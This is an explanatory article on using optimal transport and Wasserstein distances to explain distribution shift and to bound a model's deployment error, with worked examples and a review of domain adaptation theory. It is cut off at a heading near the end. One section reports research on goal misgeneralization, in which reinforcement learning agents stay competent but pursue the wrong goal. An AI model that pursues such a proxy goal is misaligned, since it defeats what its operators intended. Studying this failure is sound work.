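# Using optimal transport to explain distribution shift and anticipate model failures

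## Training data, deployment data and optimal transport

Optimal transport is a branch of mathematics that studies how to move material from one arrangement to another at the least total cost. In machine learning, the material is data. A model learns from training data and is then used on deployment data. The two often differ, because customers change their habits or a hospital replaces its scanners. A distribution shift is any difference between the distributions that produce the two datasets. Optimal transport describes the shift by matching training examples with deployment examples at the least total cost, where the cost of a match usually depends on how far apart the two examples are. The differences between matched examples are then used to explain what changed.

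Explaining a distribution shift is useful mainly because the shift can raise a model's error while the people who run the model have no direct way to notice.

### Why a deployed model's error is hard to measure

Measuring a model's error requires labels, the correct answers to check its predictions against. Training data come with labels, but deployment data mostly lack them or get them too late. Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift*, give examples from business. A bank may confirm a fraud only after an investigation, a customer's report or a chargeback. A subscription service learns that a customer has left only after a period of inactivity, and a lender learns of a default months after granting the loan. In medicine, Nguyen, Shui and colleagues (2025), in *Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels*,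 study tasks that include predicting whether a hospital patient will die within 14 days, which takes two weeks to check for patients who survive.

Operators therefore fall back on monitoring the inputs, which are available immediately. According to a literature review, *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems* (2025), methods that compare data distributions need no labels but also pick up shifts that don't affect performance, while methods that track prediction errors capture a drop in performance directly but need true labels. Leest and colleagues describe the correlation between input drift and actual performance loss as weak. They point out that a failed database join can blank out a whole group of columns with little effect on the model, while a short delay in refreshing another feature can seriously degrade its performance.

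A statistical test on samples of the training and deployment data can show whether the data have changed. Another way to check is to train a classifier to tell training inputs from deployment inputs. If it does better than chance, the two differ.

Another question is which features changed, and how. Kulinski and Inouye (2023), in *Towards Explaining Distribution Shifts*, observe that most research stops at detecting a shift and leaves the rest to a human operator. The usual practice is to compare each feature's average before and after the shift, which can miss a lot. For example, if half the customers spend more and half spend less, average spending may not change.

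A shift is harmful if it raises the model's error, and many shifts do not. For example, a test can detect with high statistical confidence a change in a feature that the model ignores.

In general, unlabelled inputs alone cannot show whether a shift harms a model's performance. *Explanatory Model Monitoring to Understand the Effects of Feature Shifts on Performance* (Decker, Thon and colleagues, 2024) cites proofs that no method can estimate performance without labels if the shift may be of any kind, because the same inputs are compatible with many different sets of correct answers. Every label-free method therefore relies on some assumption. Some need the model to be well calibrated, meaning that its stated confidence matches how often it is right. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) proposes collecting a small number of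 true labels to correct the bias that comes from relying on the model's own predictions. Optimal transport needs assumptions too, and which ones are reasonable depends on the type of shift.

### Covariate, label and concept shift

Write $x$ for the inputs and $y$ for the correct answer. Probability theory allows two ways of factoring their joint distribution:

$$P(x,y) = P(x)\,P(y\mid x) = P(y)\,P(x\mid y).$$

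In each standard type of shift, one factor changes while the other stays fixed. *A Causal Framework for Mitigating Data Shifts in Healthcare* (Butler, Riley and colleagues, 2026) illustrates each type with an everyday hospital example.

In covariate shift, $P(x)$ changes but $P(y\mid x)$ does not. For example, a model trained on younger patients might be used on older ones. The relationship between a patient's record and the outcome is the same, but the training data may contain few records like theirs, and the model may predict poorly for them.

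In label shift, $P(y)$ changes but $P(x\mid y)$ does not. For example, a disease may be more common at one hospital than at another but cause the same symptoms at both. A model trained at the hospital where the disease is rarer will tend to underestimate the risk at the other.

Concept shift is a change in $P(y\mid x)$, the rule that links inputs to correct answers. In the textbook case, $P(x)$ stays the same. For example, after doctors revise a treatment protocol, patients with the same records as last year's have different outcomes. The transport cost between the old and new inputs is zero, but the model can be wrong about every patient.

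Real shifts are seldom of a single type, and Butler and colleagues write that mixtures are more common than not in healthcare. The same change in the data can also have different causes. Leest and colleagues give the example of a music-streaming service whose model predicts which users will cancel. Recorded listening may fall because people are listening less, in which case more of them will leave. It may also fall because a failed database join has filled the activity counts with zeros for users who listen as much as ever, in which case the cancellation rate will not change. The drop can look the same in both cases, but retraining or recalibrating the model may be the right response to a real fall in listening, while a failed join requires a repair to the pipeline.

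### Ordinary error and the wrong goal

A generalization failure occurs when a model's error is substantially higher on deployment data than on held-out training data. Usually the model has become less competent, misreading unfamiliar inputs and guessing badly. A narrower and more worrying kind of failure is goal misgeneralization, in which the model stays competent but pursues the wrong goal.

The best-known demonstration comes from *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), in which Langosco, Koch and colleagues used reinforcement learning (trial and error with rewards) to train an agent on a video game called CoinRun. The agent was rewarded for reaching a coin, which in training was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the experimenters moved the coin to random places, the agent still dodged the obstacles skilfully, but it generally ignored the coin and went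 to the end of the level. Going right had earned the same reward as reaching the coin throughout training, and the agent had learned to go right.

*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) treats goal misgeneralization as a strict subset of generalization failures and illustrates the difference with a single agent. The agent had to visit coloured spheres in a hidden order, and in training it could copy an expert partner that knew the order. When the experimenters flipped its view of the world upside down, it got stuck in one spot, which is a loss of competence. When they replaced the expert with a partner that always took a wrong order, the agent followed that partner efficiently and accumulated penalties. The distinction matters for safety because the stuck agent scores near zero, while the agent that competently follows the wrong partner scores far below zero.

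Comparing training and deployment data can show what changed without showing what an agent learned. In CoinRun, it could correctly identify that the coin's position moved and little else did. But a matching of training levels with test levels involves only the levels, so it would not show that the agent had learned to run right. Even knowing which features conflict does not settle which one an agent will follow. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to find a yellow line, then offered it a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem, and so colour over shape, 89% of the time. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, ran more than 100 training pipelines in a similar maze and found that shape tended to matter more than colour. They could predict an agent's later preferences with good accuracy, but they used its training history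 and a model of how goals form.

Diversity in the training data helps. In CoinRun, placing the coin at random in just 2% of training levels greatly improved how the agent generalised. Someone who knew before deployment that the coin's position would vary could have made that change, so a good description of a shift has some value even when it cannot predict the agent's behaviour.

### The Monge and Kantorovich problems

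The mathematics began with earthworks. In 1781 Gaspard Monge asked how to carry a pile of sand into a ditch at the least cost, as the lecture notes *Statistical optimal transport* (2024) recount. For data, replace the sand with $n$ training points $x_1,\dots,x_n$ and the ditch with $n$ deployment points $y_1,\dots,y_n$. The analyst first chooses a ground cost $c(x,y)$, the price of moving one example onto another. A common choice is the squared Euclidean distance: take the difference in each feature, square it and add up. Peyré (2025), in *Optimal Transport for Machine Learners*, states the discrete version of Monge's problem as a search over all one-to-one pairings $\sigma$ for the one with the lowest average cost:

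$$\min_{\sigma}\ \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} c\big(x_i, y_{\sigma(i)}\big).$$

A transport map is a function that moves each training example to a single position so that the moved examples together have the deployment distribution.

One-to-one pairing fails as soon as the two datasets differ in size. If there is one training point and there are two deployment points, no function can send the one to both. The Soviet mathematician Leonid Kantorovich got round this in 1942 by letting points split. Give each training point a weight $a_i$ and each deployment point a weight $b_j$, with the weights on each side adding up to one. A coupling is then a table $P$ of non-negative numbers in which $P_{ij}$ states how much of training point $i$ goes with deployment point $j$. Row $i$ has to add up to $a_i$ and column $j$ to $b_j$, so that no weight appears or vanishes along the way. Kantorovich's problem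 is to find the cheapest such table:

$$\min_{P}\ \sum_{i,j} c(x_i,y_j)\,P_{ij}\quad\text{subject to}\quad \sum_j P_{ij}=a_i,\quad \sum_i P_{ij}=b_j,\quad P_{ij}\ge 0.$$

A valid table always exists because $P_{ij}=a_i b_j$, which spreads every training point over all the deployment points, meets the constraints. The problem is linear, so linear programming solves it, though large datasets usually need a faster, smoothed approximation known as Sinkhorn regularization. Small samples can give unreliable couplings. *An econometrician's guide to optimal transport* (2026) notes that when the two sets have equal numbers of equally weighted points, some one-to-one pairing is always optimal, so splitting points gives no improvement.

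The Wasserstein distance is the least cost, put into the units of the data. The two common versions are

$$W_1=\min_P \sum_{i,j}\lVert x_i-y_j\rVert\,P_{ij},\qquad W_2=\Big(\min_P \sum_{i,j}\lVert x_i-y_j\rVert^2\,P_{ij}\Big)^{1/2}.$$

$W_1$, also known as the earth mover's distance, is the average length of a move under the best plan. $W_2$ is the square root of the average squared length under its own best plan, so one long move increases it more than several short moves with the same total length. Both are true distances. They are symmetric, they equal zero only when the two distributions are identical, and the distance between two distributions is never greater than the sum of their distances to a third.

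### Why use transport when other measures exist

Statisticians had measures of difference between distributions long before anyone applied transport to machine learning. The most familiar is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

$$\mathrm{KL}(P\,\Vert\,Q)=\sum_x P(x)\log\frac{P(x)}{Q(x)},$$

which compares the two probabilities at each point $x$. It runs into trouble when $P$ gives weight to places where $Q$ gives none, because the ratio then has a zero underneath and the divergence is infinite. High-dimensional datasets are often in this position. Two cameras may never produce exactly the same grid of pixels.

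*Wasserstein GAN* (Arjovsky, Chintala and Bottou, 2017) illustrates the difference with two uniform distributions on vertical line segments of unit length, one shifted horizontally by $\theta$ from the other. For any nonzero shift, the KL divergence is infinite and the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which averages each distribution's KL divergence from their mixture, is $\log 2$. $W_1$ equals $|\theta|$, so it shrinks as the segments approach each other and grows as they separate, which is useful for tracking gradual drift.

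The KL divergence has the advantage of needing no ground cost. Converting a feature from metres to centimetres leaves it unchanged but can alter both the Wasserstein distance and the best matching. In *Towards XAI for Optimal Transport*, Naumann warns that people choose the squared Euclidean distance because it is mathematically convenient, and that it is usually a poor choice for raw image pixels. The Wasserstein distance therefore depends on the analyst's prior view of which differences count as large.

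### Four points worked through

In a small example, the training data consists of two points, $A=(1,0)$ and $B=(4,0)$, and the deployment data consists of two others, $C=(1,2)$ and $D=(4,2)$. Each point has two features and carries half the weight of its dataset. The ground cost is the squared Euclidean distance.

| | C = (1,2) | D = (4,2) |
|---|---|---|
| A = (1,0) | 0² + 2² = 4 | 3² + 2² = 13 |
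| B = (4,0) | 3² + 2² = 13 | 0² + 2² = 4 |

The transport cost is 4 + 4 for pairing A with C and B with D, and 13 + 13 for pairing A with D and B with C. The row and column constraints also allow any mixture of these two pairings, and the share $s$ of the total weight that goes from A to C determines the other three entries of the coupling.

$$P=\begin{pmatrix} s & \tfrac12-s\\ \tfrac12-s & s\end{pmatrix},\qquad 0\le s\le \tfrac12.$$

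The total cost is $4\cdot 2s + 13\,(1-2s) = 13-18s$, which is lowest at $s=\tfrac12$, the straight pairing with no splitting. The cost there is 4, so $W_2=\sqrt4=2$.

Peyré proves that the Wasserstein distance between two distributions is at least the distance between their averages. The training average is $(2.5, 0)$ and the deployment average is $(2.5, 2)$. These are exactly 2 apart, which independently confirms that no coupling could give a distance below 2.

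The squared Euclidean distance is a sum over features, so the transport cost can be split between them. In each matched pair, feature 1 contributes 0 and feature 2 contributes 4. An operator would conclude that feature 2 rose by two units for everyone and that feature 1 did not change. The KL divergence for the same four points is infinite, and it would still be infinite if the deployment points were a thousand units away.

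### From a matching to an explanation

This reading is a natural inference, but it could be wrong. Suppose that A had actually become D and B had become C. The deployment data would be the same, and the least-cost coupling would still pair A with C. It would attribute all the change to feature 2, although feature 1 had changed by three units for both points. Kulinski and Inouye make the general point that many different maps explain a shift equally well unless we assume something about its type. Choosing the least-cost map amounts to assuming that the world changed as little as possible.

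A coupling can also mislead when the mix of cases changes but no individual does. Suppose 10 of 100 training patients have a fever and 30 of 100 deployment patients do, because the hospital now admits more people with flu. Any coupling must match at least 20 training patients who have a normal temperature with deployment patients who have a fever. This could be misread as 20 patients developing a fever, when the hospital has actually admitted different people.

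Optimal transport can identify the direction of a shift better than a classifier trained to separate old data from new. Naumann compared the two on a toy dataset with two features that shifts only along the horizontal axis. The classifier separated the old and new data well, but its gradient, the direction in which its output changes fastest, also had a vertical component, although the data had not shifted vertically. The gradient from the transport solution pointed approximately along the true direction of the shift. This is one synthetic example, and Naumann presents it as preliminary.

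The four-point calculation does not take the model into account. Let A be a negative case and B a positive one, and consider two rules: "positive if feature 1 exceeds 2.5" and "positive if the two features add up to more than 2.5". Both classify A and B correctly, so the training data cannot distinguish them. On the deployment points, the first rule classifies C as negative and D as positive, while the second classifies both as positive. If each deployment point has the same label as the training point it is matched to, C is negative and D is positive. The first rule then makes no errors, and the second misclassifies C, for an error rate of one half. $W_2$ is 2 for both rules, which is a reason to be cautious about the common assumption that a larger distance means a larger loss.

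To connect the matching to the model, several methods use Shapley values, a device from game theory for dividing a joint result fairly among the players who produced it. Here the players are features. Let $v(K)$ be the result when only the features in the set $K$ take part, for instance the rise in a model's error if only those features had shifted. The Shapley value of feature $i$, among $d$ features in all, is its average marginal contribution over every order in which the features could join:

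$$\phi_i=\sum_{K\subseteq\{1,\dots,d\}\setminus\{i\}}\frac{1}{d\binom{d-1}{|K|}}\Big(v(K\cup\{i\})-v(K)\Big).$$

Suppose the error rises by 0 points if only feature 1 shifts, by 2 if only feature 2 shifts, and by 6 if both shift. Feature 1 adds 0 points when it shifts first and 4 when it shifts second, for an average of 2. Feature 2 adds 2 points when it shifts first and 6 when it shifts second, for an average of 4. These averages add up to the full 6 points, and feature 1 is assigned 2 of them even though shifting it alone does not raise the error. Calculating $v(K)$, the rise in error when only the features in $K$ shift, requires a guess at what each deployment example looked like before the shift. A coupling supplies that guess by matching each deployment example to a training example.

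If the matching between training and deployment data is wrong, a guess based on it will be wrong too. Experiments need to test whether the minimum-cost matching identifies the features that actually shifted and whether it predicts, before any labels arrive, where the model will fail.

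## What domain adaptation bounds guarantee

Domain adaptation is the study of models trained on one distribution and used on another. Much of its theory consists of upper bounds on a model's deployment error. Several of these bounds include the Wasserstein distance between training and deployment inputs, which makes them the most direct attempt to predict failure using optimal transport.

*A theory of learning from different domains* (Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues, 2009) bounds a model's error on new data by the sum of its training error, a measure of how far the inputs have shifted, and a term λ, the lowest combined error any single model could achieve on both datasets. Most later bounds follow this pattern and mainly change how the shift is measured.

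### The bound for Lipschitz models

*Wasserstein Distance Guided Representation Learning for Domain Adaptation* (Shen, Qu and colleagues, 2017) measures distribution shift with $W_1$. Its bound covers models whose predictions lie between 0 and 1 and are $K$-Lipschitz, meaning that the predictions for two examples differ by at most $K$ times the distance between the examples. Error is the average gap between the prediction and the correct answer, so a prediction of 0.9 for a positive example counts as an error of 0.1.

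Write $\mu$ for the distribution of training inputs and $\nu$ for the distribution of deployment inputs. For every $K$-Lipschitz model $h$,

$$\epsilon_{\text{dep}}(h)\ \le\ \epsilon_{\text{train}}(h)+2K\,W_1(\mu,\nu)+\lambda,\qquad \lambda=\min_{h'}\big[\epsilon_{\text{train}}(h')+\epsilon_{\text{dep}}(h')\big].$$

The minimum runs over all the $K$-Lipschitz models under consideration, and $h^*$ stands for the model that attains it.

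The proof starts from the dual form of $W_1$, which replaces the search for a cheapest coupling with a search for a function:

$$W_1(\mu,\nu)=\max_{g}\ \Big(\mathbb{E}_{\nu}[g]-\mathbb{E}_{\mu}[g]\Big)\quad\text{over all 1-Lipschitz functions } g.$$

The bound needs only half of this equality, that the two averages of $g$ differ by at most $W_1$. Under any coupling, the difference between the averages is the average change in $g$ from a training example to its match. A 1-Lipschitz function changes by no more than the distance between the two examples, so the difference is at most the average distance moved. $W_1$ is the smallest such average over all couplings, so the difference is at most $W_1$. By the Kantorovich–Rubinstein theorem, some 1-Lipschitz $g$ reaches $W_1$ exactly, which gives the other half. A $2K$-Lipschitz function can change $2K$ times as fast, so its average can differ between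 the datasets by at most $2K\,W_1$.

Now take two $K$-Lipschitz models $h$ and $h'$ and look at their disagreement, $|h(x)-h'(x)|$. Moving from $x$ to $y$ changes each model's prediction by at most $K\lVert x-y\rVert$, and therefore changes the disagreement by at most $2K\lVert x-y\rVert$. Applying the dual form to the disagreement gives

$$\epsilon_{\text{dep}}(h,h')\le\epsilon_{\text{train}}(h,h')+2K\,W_1(\mu,\nu),$$

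where $\epsilon(h,h')$ is the average disagreement on the dataset in question. No labels have come in so far.

The labels come in through $h^*$. By the triangle inequality, the gap between $h$ and the correct answers is at most the gap between $h$ and $h^*$ plus the gap between $h^*$ and the correct answers. Using this once on each dataset, with the previous line in between, gives

$$\begin{aligned}\epsilon_{\text{dep}}(h)&\le\epsilon_{\text{dep}}(h^*)+\epsilon_{\text{dep}}(h,h^*)\\&\le\epsilon_{\text{dep}}(h^*)+\epsilon_{\text{train}}(h,h^*)+2K\,W_1\\&\le\epsilon_{\text{dep}}(h^*)+\epsilon_{\text{train}}(h^*)+\epsilon_{\text{train}}(h)+2K\,W_1,\end{aligned}$$

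and the two errors of $h^*$ add up to λ. Shen and colleagues assume that one labelling rule governs both datasets, but nothing in these steps depends on it. Each triangle inequality stays within a single dataset, so the bound also holds when the rule changes.

### Two invented shifts

Suppose a model has a training error of 0.05 and $K=1$, and some other model fits both datasets perfectly, so λ is 0. One feature then rises by 3 units for every example. Neither the labels nor the model's predictions depend on this feature. The shift makes $W_1=3$, so the bound is $0.05+2\cdot 1\cdot 3+0=6.05$. The true error is still 0.05, and no error can exceed 1, so the bound is correct but useless.

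The figure of 6.05 also depends on units. Dividing the unused feature by 100 leaves the model and its errors unchanged, but $W_1$ falls to 0.03 and the bound to 0.11. An analyst who knew that the feature did not matter could shrink it to almost nothing, but would then already know what the bound was supposed to show.

In the second shift, every label flips from 0 to 1 or from 1 to 0, but the inputs do not move, so $W_1=0$. For any model and any input, the distances from the prediction to the old and new labels add up to 1, so the error rises from 0.05 to 0.95 and λ is 1. The bound is $0.05+0+1=1.05$. It holds, but its increase over the original error comes entirely from λ, not from the transport cost.

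| | Unused feature moves by 3 | Every label flips |
|---|---|---|
| Training error | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| $2K\,W_1$ | 6 | 0 |
| λ | 0 | 1 |
| Bound | 6.05 | 1.05 |
| True deployment error | 0.05 | 0.95 |

Without further information, no proof can lower the 6.05, because the bound is exact for some shifts. One example has a single training input at 0, a single deployment input at 0.1, a model $h(x)=0.5+x$, and correct probabilities $f(x)=0.5-x$. The model is correct at 0, so the training error is 0. At 0.1 the model gives 0.6 and the correct probability is 0.4, so the deployment error is 0.2. The bound is also 0.2, since $2\cdot 1\cdot 0.1=0.2$ and λ is 0. This worst case arises when the model and the labels change in opposite directions as fast as $K$ allows. Neither changes along the unused feature. $W_1$ is the same for moves of equal distance whether or not they affect the error, so the bound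 has to allow for those that do.

The Lipschitz constant $K$ can also make the bound loose. Shen and colleagues argue that the Lipschitz assumption is mild, because neural networks consist of Lipschitz layers and regularization keeps the weights small. But the usual way to get an upper limit on a network's $K$ is to multiply the constants of its layers. If each of ten layers can at most double a distance, this gives $K\le 1024$, and a Wasserstein distance of 0.001 then adds about 2 to the bound.

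Other measures of movement don't give a useful bound for the first shift either. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues look at pairs of classifiers and ask how much more often a pair can disagree on one dataset than on the other. This difference can't exceed 1, so their bound for the unused feature is at most 1.05, which is lower than 6.05 but no more informative. It reaches 1.05 if the feature has left its old range and the class of models includes one that reacts to it.

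### Why λ needs deployment labels

One of the two terms in λ is the deployment error of $h^*$, and both finding $h^*$ and measuring that error require labelled deployment data. A small labelled sample would be enough to estimate an upper limit on λ, because any model's combined error on the two datasets is at least λ. But the same sample would also give a direct estimate of the deployed model's error, so the bound would no longer be needed.

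Practitioners therefore assume that λ is small. *Addressing distributional shifts in operations management* (2023), which applies Shen and colleagues' method to order fulfilment in customized production, warns that λ can be large in practice. *PAC-Bayesian Domain Adaptation Bounds for Multiclass Learners* (2022) argues more broadly that most assumptions in this field can't be tested in practice, and that few papers test them even in controlled research settings where testing might be possible.

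λ can be large even under covariate shift, when the labelling rule has not changed. Ben-David, Luu and colleagues (2010), in *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation*, build an example from interleaved points. Put evenly spaced points on a line and number them. The odd points are the training data, all labelled 0, and the even points are the deployment data, all labelled 1. One fixed rule (odd is 0, even is 1) labels everything, so this is covariate shift. The inputs have barely moved, but a model that has learned to answer 0 everywhere is right on all the training data and wrong on all the deployment data.

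The Wasserstein bound does account for this failure. If the points are 0.01 apart, $W_1$ is 0.01. By the dual form, the average prediction of a model with $K=1$ can be at most 0.01 higher on the even points than on the odd ones. Fitting both would require a difference of 1, so λ is at least 0.99. With $K=100$, models can be steep enough to bring λ down to 0, but $2K\,W_1$ rises to 2. The sum $2K\,W_1 + λ$ is at least 1 for every $K$.

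### Kernels and finite samples

Redko, Habrard and Sebban proved a similar bound before Shen and colleagues, in *Theoretical Analysis of Domain Adaptation with Optimal Transport* (2016). Their ground cost is a distance between kernel representations of the examples, where a kernel is a function that scores how similar two examples are. Instead of using $K$, they assume that the loss, as a function of the input, has a norm of at most 1 in the space the kernel defines. Their inequality is $\epsilon_{\text{dep}}(h)\le\epsilon_{\text{train}}(h)+W_1+\lambda$, with no factor in front of $W_1$. For a non-negative kernel whose largest value is 1, no two examples are more than $\sqrt2$ apart, so the unused feature would add at most 1.41 rather than 6.

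They also deal with the fact that an analyst has samples rather than whole distributions. Their theorem uses the $W_1$ between the samples and adds

$$\sqrt{\frac{2\log(1/\delta)}{c}}\left(\frac{1}{\sqrt{N_{\text{train}}}}+\frac{1}{\sqrt{N_{\text{dep}}}}\right),$$

where $\delta$ is the accepted chance that the bound fails and $c$ is a constant below $\sqrt2$. With 10,000 examples on each side and $\delta=0.05$, the term comes to about 0.04, which looks reassuring.

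The derivation has a gap, however. The concentration theorem behind it limits the chance that a sample lies further than $t$ from its distribution, but only if the sample has at least a constant times $t^{-(d'+2)}$ points, where $d'$ is larger than the number of features. Redko and colleagues write this condition with $\delta$ in place of $t$. To get the term above, $t$ has to shrink like $1/\sqrt N$. With 10 features, the required sample size then grows faster than $N^6$, so large samples don't meet the condition and the $1/\sqrt N$ rate does not follow for them. Estimated distances in many dimensions converge much more slowly than that.

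### Moving the predicted labels too

Courty, Habrard and colleagues (2017), in *Joint distribution optimal transportation for domain adaptation*, changed what the coupling matches. A training example brings its input and its label. A deployment example has no label, so it brings its input and the model's prediction. The cost of matching training example $(x,y)$ with deployment input $x'$ is

$$\alpha\,\lVert x-x'\rVert+\mathcal{L}\big(y,h(x')\big),$$

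where $\mathcal{L}$ is the loss from predicting $h(x')$ when the answer is $y$, and $\alpha$ sets how much distance counts against disagreement. (By default they use the squared distance in the first part.)

In the four-point example from the previous section, the Wasserstein distance was the same for both classification rules. Under the joint cost, the rule that uses only feature 1 agrees with the matched training labels everywhere, so the total is $2\alpha$. The rule that adds the two features labels $C$ positive although its match $A$ is negative, so the total is $2\alpha+0.5$. The extra 0.5 is the second rule's error rate, provided that each deployment point has the label of its match.

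Their bound, for predictions between 0 and 1 and the absolute loss, and leaving out a sampling term that has the same gap as Redko and colleagues' term, is

$$\epsilon_{\text{dep}}(h)\le W_{\text{joint}}+\epsilon_{\text{train}}(h^*)+\epsilon_{\text{dep}}(h^*)+\varphi(\alpha).$$

$W_{\text{joint}}$ is the minimum joint cost, which includes the model's errors on training labels. $\varphi(\alpha)$ is an upper bound on the share of matched pairs whose outputs under $h^*$ differ by more than $\alpha$ times the distance between their inputs. Courty and colleagues call this condition probabilistic transfer Lipschitzness. It is weaker than the ordinary Lipschitz condition because a few matched pairs may differ by more than this limit.

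The weaker condition tightens the bound for the first invented shift. For a model that gives yes-or-no answers, set $\alpha=0.01$. Matching each example with its own moved copy costs $0.01\cdot3+0.05=0.08$, so $W_{\text{joint}}$ is at most 0.08. The best plan might cost less by matching examples whose true labels differ. In any such pair, either the training label disagrees with the deployment prediction, which happens in at most 8% of the matches, or the prediction is wrong, which happens in 5%. So $\varphi$ is at most 0.13 and the whole bound is at most 0.21, compared with 6.05 before. However, $\varphi$ depends on the true deployment labels, so only someone who knew that the labels did not depend on the moved feature could be sure that such a small $\alpha$ was safe.

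When the labels are flipped, the joint distance does not detect the change, just as the ordinary distance does not. Its deployment side uses the model's predictions instead of the new labels, so matching each example with itself shows that the distance is at most 0.05. The joint error of $h^*$ is again 1, and it is again the only term in the bound that reflects the change.

### What no method can estimate

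Ben-David, Luu and colleagues proved that, in general, no method for learning a good model can get from unlabelled data the information that the bounds leave in λ. Earlier work had shown that similar inputs (measured by pairs of disagreeing classifiers, as above) and a small λ are together enough to learn a good model, but covariate shift can't replace either of them. For any learning algorithm, any sample sizes and either of these two assumptions, there is a task that meets both that assumption and covariate shift, but on which the algorithm has at least an even chance of an error of one half or more.

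The argument compares two versions of the interleaved example, one where every deployment point has label 1 and one where every deployment point has label 0. Both are consistent with covariate shift because no deployment point appears in training. The algorithm receives the same training labels and the same unlabelled points in both versions, so it makes the same predictions. Its two error rates therefore add up to 1, and at least one is a half or more.

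Their paper also tests a popular remedy, giving more weight to training examples that resemble deployment data. In the first example, the training inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and all are positive except for a negative stretch just before the end. Deployment inputs all come from a short positive stretch at the very end. Each allowed model predicts positive below some cutoff and negative above it. Ordinary training picks a cutoff before the negative stretch and gets every deployment example wrong, while re-weighting gets nearly all of them right. In the second example, only the deployment labels change, to negative. Ordinary training is now perfect and re-weighting fails almost completely. The two examples can't be distinguished using the training data and the unlabelled deployment data.

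Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022), in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, proved the corresponding result for estimating error. Someone who knows the full training distribution, labels included, and the distribution of deployment inputs can work out an arbitrary classifier's deployment accuracy if and only if the assumptions about the shift leave exactly one possible rule $P(y\mid x)$ for the deployment data. Estimating accuracy is therefore as hard as finding the best predictor.

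In a hospital example with invented numbers, half of the training patients are ill. Fever occurs in 90% of the ill patients and 30% of the well ones. A model predicts illness whenever a patient has a fever, so its error is 20%. In deployment, the share of patients with a fever rises from 60% to 84%.

Under covariate shift, patients with and without a fever are each as likely to be ill as before. The model misdiagnoses 25% of patients with a fever and 12.5% of those without, so its error rises to 23%. Under label shift, each symptom is as common among the ill and among the well as before, so 84% of patients can have a fever only if 90% are ill. The model misdiagnoses 10% of the ill and 30% of the well, so its error falls to 12%. The unlabelled data are identical in both cases, even though the error rises in one and falls in the other. Garg and colleagues make the same point with two overlapping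 bell curves, and conclude that a method that is right under covariate shift must be wrong under label shift.

An analyst who knows whether covariate shift or label shift holds can estimate the deployment error by re-weighting the training errors. Each weight is the ratio of deployment frequency to training frequency, computed for inputs under covariate shift and for labels under label shift. The covariate shift estimate also requires overlap, meaning that every kind of input in deployment also occurs in training, and the interleaved points violate this.

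A third option is to assume smoothness. If the labelling rule is $K$-Lipschitz and does not change, it is one of the models λ is minimized over, so λ is 0 and the Wasserstein bound holds without overlap. *A Theory of Random Graph Shift in Truncated-Spectrum vRKHS* (2026) applies this approach to graph data. It assumes that both datasets share one labelling function in a suitable kernel space, and its bound has no λ, only the training error plus a smoothness constant times $W_1$. *Minimax Statistical Learning with Wasserstein Distances* (2017) also gives a bound with no term for how close the best predictors on the two datasets are. The flipped-label example shows that any bound of this kind must assume there is no concept shift.

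All these workarounds assume plenty of data. In *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation*, Ben-David and Urner show that even under very strong assumptions, the number of examples needed grows without limit as the set of possible inputs grows. In some settings, though, most of those examples can be unlabelled deployment data, which are much easier to collect.

### Bounds as training objectives

The bounds have been more useful for training models than for forecasting their errors. Two of the three terms, the training error and the distance, can be measured without deployment labels, so an engineer can try to make both small at once. Engineers usually do this by measuring the distance between embeddings instead of raw inputs. *Barycentric-alignment and reconstruction loss minimization for domain generalization* (2021) justifies this approach with a bound whose distance term is based on $W_2$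 between embeddings. The approach also suits the first invented shift, because an embedding that leaves out the unused feature stays the same when that feature shifts.

Shen and colleagues' method trains three networks together. The first turns inputs into embeddings, and the second predicts labels from them. The third, the critic, is trained to find the 1-Lipschitz function whose average differs most between training and deployment embeddings. By the dual form, this difference in averages estimates $W_1$. The embedding network learns to reduce both the label loss and the critic's estimate.

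The experiments used Amazon reviews of books, DVDs, electronics and kitchen appliances, training on one category and predicting whether reviews in another were positive. Over the twelve pairs of categories, the method's average accuracy was 82.4%, against 77.8% with no adaptation and between 80.7% and 82.2% for three other methods of aligning embeddings. On photographs of objects from four collections, the average rose from 85.4% to 92.7%. For every method, the paper reports the best result from a search over settings. This presumably means the settings were chosen by accuracy on labelled deployment data, so a team without such labels could not choose them the same way.

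Courty and colleagues minimize their joint distance by alternating between finding the best coupling for the current model and refitting the model to the labels that the coupling carries over. Over fifteen rounds, accuracy rose from 80.9% to 87.8%, from 75.6% to 83.4% and from 89.1% to 92.3% on three pairs from the same kind of photograph benchmark. *DeepJDOT* (2018) addresses two drawbacks of the original method. The coupling grows with the product of the two sample sizes, so DeepJDOT computes small couplings on batches of data. Distances between raw images can be uninformative, so it measures the cost in a network's embedding.

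Reducing $W_1$ can increase the third term, λ, because it changes the embedding, and λ depends on how well a model can perform with the new embedding. Redko and colleagues warn that a transport plan may send positive training examples to negative deployment points, or send a positive and a negative training example to the same deployment point, where no classifier can separate them.

An example with one feature shows how severe this can be. The training data are $-2$ (negative) and $-1$ (positive), and the deployment data are $1$ (positive) and $2$ (negative). A single rule, positive if $x$ lies between $-1.5$ and $1.5$, classifies all four correctly, so λ is 0. An embedding that adds 3 to inputs below 0 and leaves the others unchanged maps both datasets to $\{1,2\}$, which reduces $W_1$ from 3 to 0. But 1 is now negative and 2 is positive in training, while the labels are reversed in deployment.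 A model with no training error is therefore wrong about every deployment example, and λ rises from 0 to 1. The embedding $|x|$ also makes the two datasets identical, but with it a model with no training error is right about every deployment example. Both embeddings allow a training error of 0 and a distance of 0, so the training objective does not favor $|x|$.

*On Learning Invariant Representations for Domain Adaptation* also gives a counterexample in which a model with aligned embeddings and low training error still fails in deployment.

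Differences in how common each class is cause a related problem. If 10% of training patients and 30% of deployment patients have a disease, and the embeddings of the two groups have identical distributions, then any model using those embeddings predicts the disease equally often in both. Its error rates on the two groups therefore add up to at least 20 percentage points, so λ is at least 0.2. Redko and colleagues recommend adding a penalty to the transport problem for sending training examples of different classes to the same deployment point. The penalty uses only training labels, so it can keep the classes apart but can't detect when a class is matched to the wrong deployment points.

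### Newer bounds and their tightness

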